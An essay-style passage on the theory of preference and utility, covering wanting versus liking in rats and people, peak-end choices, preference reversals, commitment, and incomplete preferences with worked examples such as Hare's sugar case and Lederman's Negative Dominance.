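In *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, Berridge and Aldridge (2008) describe an experiment by their colleague Cindy Wyvell. Rats first learned to press a lever for sugar. In separate sessions, they received free sugar, always together with a particular light or sound. In the test, the lever no longer delivered anything, so only the rats' expectations could keep them pressing. Some rats had received amphetamine, which releases dopamine, injected into a brain region called the nucleus accumbens, while others had received salt water. The light or sound came on for 30 seconds from time to time.

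The rats pressed harder while the cue was on. Amphetamine quadrupled this effect but did not change how much they pressed between cues, even though the drug was active throughout the half-hour session. In a related experiment, amphetamine did not increase "liking" for real sugar.

Not everyone accepts Berridge's account of dopamine. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments by John Salamone and colleagues in which changes in dopamine altered how much effort animals would make to get the food they preferred, but not which food they preferred when it was freely available. On this alternative view, dopamine affects how much an animal minds the effort a reward requires, rather than how attractive the reward is. Wyvell's result is hard to explain on this view, because a drug that only made effort less unpleasant should also have increased pressing between cues. But both accounts imply that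 how hard an animal works for food can change while its enjoyment of the food stays the same.

Wanting and enjoying usually go together. Berridge and his colleagues found tiny regions of the rat brain where an opioid drug doubles or triples the "liking" expressions that sweet tastes produce and also makes the rats eat about three times as much. Separating the two takes a fairly specific intervention, which may be why it seemed so natural to treat them as a single quantity.

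Wanting and enjoying also seem to be separate in people. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, but Robinson and Berridge report that patients rate the pleasantness of sugar and milkshakes normally, even when they are apathetic towards such rewards. Addiction seems to involve the opposite problem. Repeated drug use can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to drug cues, sometimes for years. She may then have strong urges to take a drug that she no longer expects to enjoy much and sincerely wants to give up.

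In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too low to produce any pleasure or arousal they could report. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, treats such cases as evidence that "wanting" differs from desire in the ordinary sense, in which a person has a goal in mind and can say what it is. "Wanting" normally makes these desires more urgent, but it can also occur without them.

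### Choosing the longer pain

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) introduced names for two things that economists had called utility. Decision utility is the weight that an outcome has in a person's decisions, which an observer infers from her choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is when it happens, which is what Bentham meant by the word. In the paper's example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock every time he removes the toast. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him, although their experienced utility is very different.

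To measure the experienced utility of a whole episode, they start with instant utility u(t), the pleasure or distress at time t, and add it up over the duration of the episode:

U(episode) = ∫ u(t) dt

This formula gives every moment equal weight and assumes that the value of one moment does not depend on the others. Someone who thinks that a happy ending can redeem a difficult life would reject it. But it also implies that adding more pain to the end of a painful episode makes the episode worse, which is hard to deny for simple sensations.

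In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) found that people's choices violate this principle. Thirty-two male students held one hand in moderately painful 14 °C water for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but less so. Half did the short trial first, and half did the long one first. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

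Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. In a second version without continuous ratings of discomfort, 24 of 37 chose it. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt better. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

The explanation that Kahneman and his co-authors favour is that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last one, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. In an earlier study, people read ratings of discomfort that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. We can compare two of the series:

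| Ratings | Sum | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 |

The longer series contained more discomfort, but people judged it much less unpleasant. The same pattern appeared among 682 patients who had a colonoscopy. For a randomly selected half, doctors left the tube in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what had come before. Patients in this half remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

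A defender of utility can reply that the students wanted to avoid pain but were mistaken about which trial had hurt more, so a single utility function still describes what they were trying to achieve. Most of them did say that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. The reply seems right, but it means that an observer can't infer how much an experience hurts from whether people choose to repeat it. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students accepted extra pain in exchange for a better memory, because nothing the students said referred to such a trade. They also think that if the experimenters had offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, nobody would have preferred to keep a hand in the water.

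The experiment with amphetamine is harder to explain as a mistake about what would be pleasant. Berridge and Aldridge distinguish decision utility from predicted utility, which is how much an agent expects to enjoy something. They call a choice irrational only if its decision utility exceeds its predicted utility. A student who chooses the long trial because he remembers it as less painful is mistaken but not irrational in this sense. They argue that Wyvell's rats probably did not expect sugar to become more delicious for 30 seconds at a time, and that their extra effort was therefore irrational.

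Evidence about what a rat expects is indirect, but recordings from brain cells support the view that amphetamine can increase wanting without strengthening the rat's predictions. In research described in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats encountered two cues in succession before receiving sugar. Cells in a region called the ventral pallidum normally responded most to the first cue, the earliest sign that sugar was coming. Amphetamine shifted the cells' response towards the second cue, without changing their response to the sugar itself. If the drug had simply strengthened the rats' predictions, we would expect a stronger response to the first cue instead.

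We could still write a utility function for Wyvell's rats by treating sugar with the cue on and sugar with the cue off as different outcomes. This would fit the rats' behavior, but it would assign a higher utility to the same sugar, with the same taste, because a sound was playing. That is reasonable if utility measures motivation, but we have no reason to accept it if utility is supposed to measure how good the sugar is for the rat.

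Kahneman and colleagues apply their measure of experienced utility only where "a separate value judgment" establishes that it is a relevant standard. They do not claim that pleasure is all that matters. A painter who has struggled all his life to master his craft may have had less pleasure than his neighbours and still not want to trade lives with them.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

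So far we have assumed that people at least have definite preferences when they choose. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that cast doubt on this. They offered people pairs of bets with similar expected payments, in which one bet gave a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Here is a pair of this kind, with invented figures:

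- The safe bet gives a 90% chance of $10, so it pays $9 on average.
- The long shot gives a 20% chance of $45, so it also pays $9 on average.

Participants chose between the bets in each pair. They also priced each bet separately, stating the lowest amount they would sell it for if they owned it. Many chose the safe bet but set a higher price on the long shot. Most of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants did this every time they chose the safe bet.

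Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but asks $7 to sell the safe bet and $11 to sell the long shot. If her prices are accurate, she is indifferent between the safe bet and $7, and between the long shot and $11. She prefers $11 to $7, so by transitivity she should prefer the long shot, but she chose the safe bet. No utility function can represent both her choice and her prices, whatever her attitude to risk.

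The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the result came from some flaw in the psychologists' methods. Perhaps the participants had no incentive to think carefully, or asked for inflated prices out of habit, as people do when they bargain. In 1979 they published experiments designed to rule out such explanations. Some participants received a fixed payment, while others received real money that depended on their answers. In both groups, people who had chosen the safe bet set a higher price on the long shot more often than not, and the opposite reversal was much rarer.

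A common explanation is that the two questions draw attention to different features of the bets. When people choose, they focus on the chance of winning. When they name a price, they have to answer in dollars, so they start from the size of the prize and don't reduce it enough for the chance of winning nothing. Slovic and others concluded more generally that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. On this view, people put together an answer from whatever the question makes prominent, so different questions can lead to different answers, and there is no number already in a person's head that choices and prices both measure.

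If this is right, it is a problem for both realist and formalist readings of utility. A realist would have to say which of the two answers shows how strong the desire really is, and a formalist has no single ranking for the utility function to summarise.

Defenders of utility have pointed out that the usual way of paying people to report honest prices rewards honesty only if their preferences satisfy Independence. People who violate Independence might report misleading prices even if their preferences are perfectly transitive. But later experiments that avoided this method also found preference reversals. A better reply is that the two bets in each pair are about equally good and few people have ever had to price bets like these. The evidence that people construct their preferences is strongest when options are unfamiliar or closely matched. It doesn't show that people have no settled preferences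 at all, since nobody has to construct a preference for $50 over $5.

### Acting against one's own interests

Economists have sometimes tried to avoid psychology. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without referring to mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. Sen's *Rational Fools* objects to using one ordering for both choice and welfare. That objection applies here, because if "she prefers it" just means that she chooses it, we need a further argument to show that it makes her better off.

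Sen made this objection more precise by distinguishing between sympathy and commitment. If hearing about the torture of strangers makes you feel sick, and you act to stop it partly for that reason, you are acting from sympathy. If it does not make you feel any worse, but you think it is wrong and are prepared to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Sympathy fits quite easily into the standard picture, because other people's welfare can be included among the things that affect yours. Commitment does not, because it can lead you to choose an option that you expect to leave you worse off than another available option. Even someone who makes no mistakes may therefore not choose what is best for their own welfare.

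Sen wanted to give each person several rankings, which can themselves be ranked. Suppose a woman with a free evening can stay at home, visit a sick friend, or answer calls for a charity.

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow self-interest | Home | Friend | Charity |
| Self-interest with sympathy | Friend | Home | Charity |
| What she thinks is right | Charity | Friend | Home |

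She visits her friend. She may also believe that it would be better to act on the bottom ranking than on the middle one, and on the middle one than on the top one. This ranking of rankings allows us to describe moral progress, hypocrisy or a wish to be a different sort of person. A utility function fitted to her choices would recover at most the middle ranking.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar distinction in 1971 without using rankings. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as the wish not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt was especially interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Not all second-order desires are volitions. In his example, a doctor who treats addicts wants to crave a drug so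 that he knows what the craving is like, but he doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

Frankfurt compared two addicts who crave the same drug. One hates her addiction and wants to act on her desire to stay clean, but the craving is too strong. The other, whom he called a wanton, doesn't care which of her desires she acts on. Both take the drug, and a utility function fitted to their behavior may be the same for both. Yet only the unwilling addict can truthfully say that the craving moved her against her will.

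Including the agent's desires in the descriptions of outcomes would not let us represent this with a single utility function. The unwilling addict might rank being clean without craving above being clean with it, and both above taking the drug. This ranking is coherent and expresses part of what she cares about, but it doesn't determine what she does this evening. We would still need one function for her judgement and another for her behaviour.

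It is less clear why the second-order desire should have more authority than the craving. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is just another desire, and that someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires too. He thought the important distinction was between what a person desires and what she values, meaning what she judges to be good. On this view, the unwilling addict's second-order desire matters because it reflects her judgement that a life without the drug would be better.

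### One ranking that includes everything

The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees with Sen about people but disagrees about what economists should mean by preference. In ordinary speech, someone might say that she would prefer to stay at home but has promised to visit her friend. Her preference is then only one consideration, and her promise outweighs it. Hausman argues that in economics a preference is a total comparative evaluation. It ranks the options by taking into account everything that affects the person's choice, except her beliefs and the constraints on what she can do. Her promise affects her choice, so it is part of this evaluation, and in this sense she prefers to visit her friend.

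On this definition, commitment is no longer a counterexample to the claim that people choose what they prefer. People can also prefer something without believing it would make them better off. A voter can prefer that one party wins the Senate while knowing that the result will not affect her interests. She also doesn't choose the winner, so Hausman denies that preferences are simply choices. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, two men go to the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he wrongly thinks his favourite is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, and we can't tell their preferences apart without knowing what they believe.

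Hausman's account therefore keeps the standard theory's most useful feature, the ability to explain and predict choices from a single ranking together with beliefs and constraints. It does not require people to be selfish or well informed, and a total ranking can rest partly on whims. Hausman accepts that nobody has a complete and stable ranking of everything, and he regards the axioms as an idealisation that works reasonably well in limited settings, such as choosing among a few cars. Preference reversals show that this idealisation can fail even with only two options, and he acknowledges that theories of constructed preference threaten the structure of the standard theory.

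If preferences include commitments, satisfying someone's preferences may not benefit her, so economists need another way to measure benefit, such as by assessing what people are able to do and be, as Sen proposes. A total ranking also doesn't show whether a donor gives out of pity or duty, although her motive may affect how she responds if the next appeal has no photograph of a hungry child. Hausman agrees that his notion of preference is very poor for understanding deliberation, and formal models of reasons are meant to represent what it leaves out.

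An unwilling addict takes a drug even though she judges that it would be better not to. If preferences determine choices, her craving must be part of her total evaluation, and we have to say that she prefers to take the drug. Hausman, replying to a different critic, says that in calling preferences evaluations he means only that they are rankings that influence choice. This makes the account consistent, but an evaluation in this sense need not be a judgement that anything is good. If we instead use "evaluation" only for what she judges to be better, her preferences no longer determine what she does. Hausman himself says that the standard model of choice is uninformative when we are interested in how desire, intention and self-command interact.

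## What if an agent cannot rank two options?

Hausman's total ranking requires a person to weigh everything that matters to her and reach a comparison, which she sometimes can't do. Suppose a student has to choose between a career in law, which would pay better, and one as a clarinettist, which would be more fulfilling. She knows a lot about both and has thought about them for months, but she still doesn't prefer either career to the other.

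She is not indifferent between law and music, even though she cannot rank them. Suppose the orchestra now offers a slightly higher salary. She prefers this offer to the original one, but she still cannot rank it against law. If law and music had been equally good for her, the extra money would have led her to prefer music, just as an extra dollar would decide a choice between two $50 notes.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Write L for law, M for music and M+ for improved music. She prefers M+ to M. If she were indifferent between L and M (L ~ M), transitivity would imply that she also prefers M+ to L, but she doesn't. She therefore has a preferential gap between L and M, which violates Completeness. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of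 the axioms of utility theory and doubted it even as a standard of rationality.

One could resist the argument by denying that indifference is transitive. Someone may be indifferent between coffee with no sugar and coffee with one grain, between one grain and two, and so on, without being indifferent between no sugar and three spoonfuls. But this happens because she can't taste a single grain, so it doesn't explain the case of the student, who can easily notice the higher salary.

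### Incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that in such cases neither career is better and they are not equally good, so no comparison between them is true. He used the term "mark of incommensurability" for the fact that slightly improving one career does not make it better than the other.

Ruth Chang thinks the careers are comparable, but that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only ways in which two things can compare. She calls the fourth relation parity. Her main argument starts from a career that is clearly worse than law, and so comparable with it, such as being a dreadful clarinettist who can barely find work. We then improve this career in many small steps until we reach the one the student is considering. Chang argues that a small improvement in one respect cannot make two comparable options incomparable. If she is right, the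 student's two careers must be comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. A sceptic will reply that the argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

John Broome explains this by saying that "better than" is vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and there may be no exact salary at which music becomes better than law. If both musical careers fall in the borderline region, it is neither true nor false that either is better than law. Each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking of the careers, but nothing about the careers or the word makes one ranking the right one.

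The remaining explanation is ignorance. One career may be better for the student, or the two may be exactly equal, and she may not know which. A small rise in salary wouldn't settle it because her uncertainty about how they compare is larger than the rise. This explanation is plausible for careers, since a student at twenty can't know how she will feel about contract law at fifty. It is less plausible for Chang's example of someone who has just tasted a cup of tea and a cup of coffee and finds neither better. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, says that in at least some of our hard choices, more thought or a few more years with a psychoanalyst would not reveal a hidden preference.

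Raz, Chang and Broome are mainly concerned with which option is better, whereas Completeness in decision theory is usually about an agent's attitudes. *Hard Choices Made Harder* therefore distinguishes parity, a relation between the values of two items, from "ambivalence", a psychological state that belongs with desire rather than belief. An agent could be ambivalent between two options even if one of them is in fact better. Ambivalence is the relevant notion for a theory of what moves an agent, and we can test for it with the small-improvement argument.

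### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

An experimenter who lets people answer "either" can't tell whether they are indifferent or unable to rank the options, but she can improve one option and ask again. Someone who was indifferent should now choose the improved option, while someone who couldn't rank the two may still not choose it.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, used this idea to look for gaps that arise because people don't know the odds. Participants chose between a bet with unknown odds and each of a series of bets with known odds, or left the choice to a random device. Someone with complete preferences should be indifferent at no more than one point in the series, because raising the known chance of winning makes that bet strictly better. A person who leaves the choice to the device over a range of known odds doesn't fit this description. About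 half of the participants made choices inconsistent with complete preferences and Certainty Independence, a weaker form of Independence that covers only mixtures with a sure outcome.

Another possible explanation of this result is that a person who dislikes unknown odds might have complete preferences but like randomising because it spreads her risk. Her preferences would violate Certainty Independence rather than Completeness. Cettolin and Riedl therefore designed another experiment to separate the two explanations. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports that about half of the subjects behaved as predicted by a version of Truman Bewley's model of incomplete preferences that gives less weight to less plausible odds. In Bewley's model, a person prefers one bet to another only if it is better on every estimate of the odds that she takes seriously. Mistakes, intransitive indifference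 and a tendency to distort probabilities could not explain the pattern.

These results concern unsettled beliefs about the odds, so they don't show that people have gaps like the student's, which come from unsettled values. A more recent experiment supports the view that no single explanation covers everyone who randomises. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) found that even flexible models of complete preferences often could not account for participants' choices. They attribute deliberate randomisation to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

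### A set of utility functions

No single utility function can represent a preferential gap, because of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. But several functions together can. Suppose we keep Transitivity and Independence and drop Completeness. We also need a suitable form of Continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, and the sequences approach L and M, then L ≽ M. For a finite set of outcomes, a preference relation (which we assume ranks every lottery at least as good as itself) satisfies these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

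L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every function u in U.

In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) credits this kind of representation to Aumann and to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok. Aumann showed in 1962 that some single function agrees with every comparison the agent makes. But that function also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so we need the whole set of functions to recover her gaps.

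Let us score each career for pay and fulfilment. Law gets (10, 4), music (4, 10) and improved music (5, 11), so the improvement now adds a little to both. Suppose the student's utility functions have the form

u(pay, fulfilment) = w · pay + (1 − w) · fulfilment,

where w is the weight on pay. She has no settled view about the right weight, but rejects anything below 0.3 or above 0.7. Her set U contains one function for every w in between. Since utility changes in a straight line as w changes, we only need to check the two ends.

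| Career | Utility when w = 0.3 | Utility when w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Law (10, 4) | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Music (4, 10) | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Improved music (5, 11) | 9.2 | 6.8 |

Improved music scores 1 more than music on every function, so she prefers it. Law scores less than either musical career when w is 0.3 and more than either when w is 0.7, so she has a gap between law and each of them. A large enough improvement would make her prefer the musical career to law. For example, a musical career of (8, 11) would score 10.1 and 8.9, and she would prefer it.

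Chang's series of small steps would break down for this student between musical careers of (4, 6.5) and (4, 6.6). The first scores 5.75 and 4.75, so law is better on every function. The second scores 5.82 when w is 0.3, just above law, and the gap begins. A tiny improvement can take her from clearly preferring law to having no preference. Chang could object that this sharp boundary is only a product of the model, and that nobody's weights stop at exactly 0.3. Broome could use the same model and treat each function as one way of making "better" precise. The theorem is compatible with both views.

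Something similar happens when we apply the method we used for the traveller's utilities. If the best career is (11, 11) and the worst is (0, 0), we can offer the student a gamble between them in place of law. She prefers law if the chance of the best career is below about 53%, and she prefers the gamble if it is above about 75%. Between these figures she has a gap, and no single chance makes her indifferent, so the form of Continuity that von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof uses fails. The range is the same for the original musical career, and it overlaps with the range for the improved one, which she clearly prefers to the original. This is why we cannot simply replace each utility by an interval.

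The theorem can be explained geometrically. By Independence, whether L is at least as good as M depends only on how much the probability of each outcome changes when L replaces M. If a change is acceptable to the agent, so is the same change on a larger or smaller scale, and so is the sum of two acceptable changes. The acceptable changes therefore form a convex cone, a wedge-shaped region with its point at zero. Such a region is the overlap of half-spaces, each of which lies on one side of a flat boundary through zero. Each half-space contains the changes that don't lower expected utility according to a particular utility function. Adding Completeness widens the cone into a single half-space, which corresponds to one utility function.

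In the student's case, only her values are unsettled. Nau also considers agents with unsettled beliefs, whether or not their values are settled. If we drop Completeness from the usual axioms for bets on uncertain events, a set of functions can still represent the agent's preferences. But in some of these functions, the utility of an outcome may depend on the event that produces it. Nau needs a stronger axiom to ensure that every function needed for the representation separates into a probability for each event and a fixed utility for each outcome.

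### Desirable gambles

Statisticians who study imprecise probabilities arrived at the same mathematics by asking which gambles an agent would accept, rather than which options she prefers. A gamble f specifies how much utility she would gain or lose in each possible state of the world. If she is rational, she accepts any gamble that might win and cannot lose, and refuses any sure loss. If she accepts f, she also accepts it at larger or smaller stakes, and if she accepts f and g, she accepts f + g. The gambles she accepts, called desirable gambles, therefore form a convex cone.

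Suppose an agent thinks that the chance of a bent coin landing heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. She accepts a bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails, because even at 0.4 it is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. She doesn't accept a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, because at 0.4 it is worth −0.2. She doesn't accept the reverse bet either, because at 0.6 it is also worth −0.2. If we raise the prize for heads from 1 to 1.2, she still doesn't accept, so her attitude passes the small-improvement test. An agent with complete preferences would accept at least one side of every such bet.

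The gaps in her ranking also show up in her prices. She will buy a ticket that pays 1 on heads for anything below 0.4 and sell it for anything above 0.6, but will do neither in between. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti assumed that an agent has one fair price at which she would both buy and sell, and derived probabilities from such prices.

Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, prove that this theory is equivalent to the theory of incomplete preferences, provided that there is a worst option and gambles can pay out in several kinds of prize. To translate between them, we treat the exchange of one lottery for another as a gamble that raises the probability of some prizes and lowers the probability of others. The agent prefers the new lottery exactly when this gamble is desirable. Zaffalon and Miranda argue that decision theory should start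 from desirability rather than preference, partly because a cone of gambles can represent distinctions that a set of probabilities does not. For instance, a cone can determine what the agent should accept after learning that an event she gave zero probability has happened.

### Choosing without a best option

The student still has to do something. The usual rule permits her to choose any option to which she prefers nothing else available. If she can choose between law, music and improved music, she may take law or improved music, but not the original musical career. The rule doesn't require her to be indifferent between the two permitted careers, and it does not determine which one she takes. (If she applies it to one trade at a time, she may end up with something worse than she started with, which is the basis of a well-known objection to gaps.)

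An observer can easily misread her choices. If she faces the same choice repeatedly, she may pick law on Monday and music on Tuesday without changing her mind. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person forced to choose between options she finds incomparable will look imperfectly rational to a machine learning her preferences. They point out that developers often train language models on comparisons in which people must pick the better of two answers and cannot say that they are unable to compare them.

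The rule is fairly permissive. Suppose the student can also manage an orchestra, a compromise that scores (6.5, 6.5) and so has a utility of 6.5 on every function. It beats law when w is 0.3 and music when w is 0.7, so she doesn't prefer either career to it, and the rule permits it. But it is never the best of the three, because at every weight either law or music scores at least 7. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits only options that are best on at least one function in the set. That rule would exclude managing an orchestra.

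Suppose she can also toss a fair coin to choose between law and music. The toss has an expected utility of 7 on every function, because a higher weight on pay raises the utility of law by as much as it lowers the utility of music. She therefore prefers the toss to managing the orchestra, although she prefers neither law nor music to managing the orchestra. This may seem strange, and such cases have led some philosophers to doubt that a set of utility functions is the right model of a gap.

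### Should you take the sugar?

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a related problem. Two items A and B are such that you have no preference between them, and a slight improvement to either doesn't change that. You prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but have no preference between A and B+, or between B and A+. A coin then determines which item you get. In terms of the student's careers, with an improved legal career of (11, 5), we can set out the choice like this:

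| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No sugar | Law (10, 4) | Music (4, 10) |
| Sugar | Improved music (5, 11) | Improved law (11, 5) |

There is a strong argument for taking the sugar. It changes the student's prospects from equal chances of law and music to equal chances of improved law and improved music. She has no reason to care whether heads or tails leads to a particular career, so the sugar gives her the same chance of each career in a version she prefers. This argument applies stochastic dominance, the principle that one should prefer a gamble that offers better chances of preferred outcomes.

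But she can also argue that she doesn't have to take the sugar. If the coin lands heads, taking it gives her improved music instead of law. If it lands tails, taking it gives her improved law instead of music. She doesn't prefer improved music to law, or improved law to music. She already knows that she won't wish she had taken the sugar when she learns how the coin landed, so it seems odd to say that she must take it now.

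Hare writes that the problem leads to "a fork in the road" for decision theorists, and he extended the theory in both directions. Prospectism applies each utility function in the set to the whole gamble, and permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function. Taking the sugar has an expected utility of 8 on every function and leaving it has 7, so prospectism requires the student to take it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Limits of Kindness* explains that deferentialism allows her to defer to what she would think if she knew how the coin had landed. She may therefore use different functions for different states. If she uses w = 0.7 for heads and w = 0.3 for tails, the career without sugar is worth 8.2 in either state and the career with sugar 6.8, so she may leave the sugar.

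Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that we can't generally defer to our better-informed selves in this way. Suppose one gamble on a fair coin gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. You know that you will not be indifferent between them once you learn the result, but you should obviously be indifferent now. So you should not defer to your future self's lack of indifference, and a defender of deferentialism has to explain why you should defer to your future self's lack of preference.

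They also offer a positive argument for the sugar. If one option is worse than another in every respect, even someone with gaps should not care which side of a fair coin leads to which of them. For instance, she should be indifferent between getting an apple on heads and poison on tails, and getting poison on heads and the apple on tails. The same goes for an orange and poison. Now take three equally likely states that lead to an apple, an orange and poison, in that order. We can swap the apple with the poison, then the poison with the orange, and then the poison with the apple:

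apple, orange, poison → poison, orange, apple → orange, poison, apple → orange, apple, poison

Each swap leaves the third state alone, and she is indifferent to each swap. By transitivity, she is indifferent between the first arrangement and the last, which differ only in that the apple and the orange are swapped. So she should not care which side of a coin gives her the apple and which the orange, even if she can't compare apples with oranges. This is enough to settle the sugar case, because we can match improved law with law and improved music with music.

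This argument relies on the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets us ignore states in which two gambles have the same result. Some philosophers reject that principle for other reasons, but I think deferentialism has more serious problems than this.

It also permits some choices that have nothing to do with incomparability. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* considers Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and values each extra matchstick as much as the last. She is offered a coin toss that would give her a hundred matchsticks on heads and take one away on tails, leaving her marbles unchanged. Lederman shows that Hare's version of deferentialism permits her to refuse, because she may give matchsticks very little weight if the coin lands heads and a great deal if it lands tails. Hare ultimately rejected the theory.

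### Negative dominance

Someone who takes the sugar can point to a prize that she prefers to one of the alternatives, since improved law is better than law. Lederman's main example has no such prize. Mira has five marbles and five matchsticks. She would gladly accept more of either, but she cannot rank keeping what she has against giving up two of one to gain four of the other. Lederman's Hard Game offers her a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks.

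On average, the game gives her one extra matchstick and one extra marble. She values both linearly and is neutral about risk, so it seems she should prefer to play. But she will take home only one of the possible results, and she doesn't prefer either to what she has. Lederman states this objection as a principle called Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, she must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible decision theory satisfies this principle when preferences are complete.

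One might reply that averages simply don't apply to games in which both goods are at stake. But Lederman derives the preference for playing from weaker assumptions. He applies averages only to games in which a single good varies, and uses Independence to combine them. Writing each prize as (matchsticks, marbles), with (0, 0) for what Mira has now, the argument goes as follows:

1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for marbles.
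2. By Independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and the roll of a fair four-sided die with the prizes (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. We add four marbles to the prize (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to the prize (0, −4). The prizes are now (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4). She prefers this improved roll to (0, 0).
4. The prizes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is as good as (−2, 4). Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
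5. By Independence, the improved roll is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she prefers the Hard Game to (0, 0).

This conclusion contradicts Negative Dominance. Since every set of utility functions satisfies Independence, the standard model of gaps implies the conclusion if Mira values the two goods as described.

Francis and Gustafsson think we should give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a choice between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, and an even gamble between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the first job is better on average in both pay and holiday. Someone who values money and holidays linearly could reasonably prefer the first job to the gamble, even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. They say Negative Dominance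 involves an "overall-ranking fetish", because it requires an agent to care about how outcomes rank overall, beyond the features that determine her ranking.

Lederman would reply that averages leave out something important. The Hard Game has the same average as a toss in which Mira gains four of each good or loses two of each. In that toss she might win something she clearly prefers, whereas in the Hard Game she always gives up some of one good to get more of the other. He also finds it bizarre that she should be unable to choose between keeping what she has and making either exchange, yet know exactly what to do once a coin will pick the exchange.

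Playing may seem appealing partly because we imagine that Mira can play repeatedly. If she plays twice, there is a 50% chance that each outcome occurs once, which leaves her with two extra matchsticks and two extra marbles. She prefers that to what she has, so Negative Dominance allows her to prefer two games to none. It forbids only preferring a single game to none, since gains and losses cannot balance out in one game.

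Lederman develops a theory that keeps both gaps and Negative Dominance by giving up Independence. He proves that it is consistent and that it can respect stochastic dominance, so it can still imply that the student should take the sugar. But giving up Independence also means giving up the representation by a set of utility functions. Lederman himself expresses some doubt about whether his theory is correct.

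The remaining possibility, which he calls the "nuclear option", is to deny that rational preferences can be incomplete. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) uses a similar conflict to argue against incomparability of value. It replaces Independence with the assumption that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann gains four units of benefit and Ben loses two, or the reverse. Each gains one unit on average, so the toss seems better than doing nothing. But if we can't compare one person's gain with the other's loss, and so neither result is better than doing nothing, Negative Dominance implies that the toss isn't better either.

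This conflict would not arise if all benefits were comparable. But someone who is sure that the student with two careers is not irrational can instead treat the argument as evidence against Negative Dominance. She then has to accept that a lottery can be better than a sure thing even though none of the lottery's outcomes is better than that sure thing. The example of the job with 35 days of holiday suggests that this may be easier to accept than it first appears.

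## Does an agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility pay for it?

Suppose an orchestra has offered the student the improved salary. She gives up this offer for a job at a law firm, and then gives up the law job for the orchestra job at its original salary. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, because she can't rank the law job against the orchestra job at either salary. But she ends up with the same orchestra job for less money than she was first offered.

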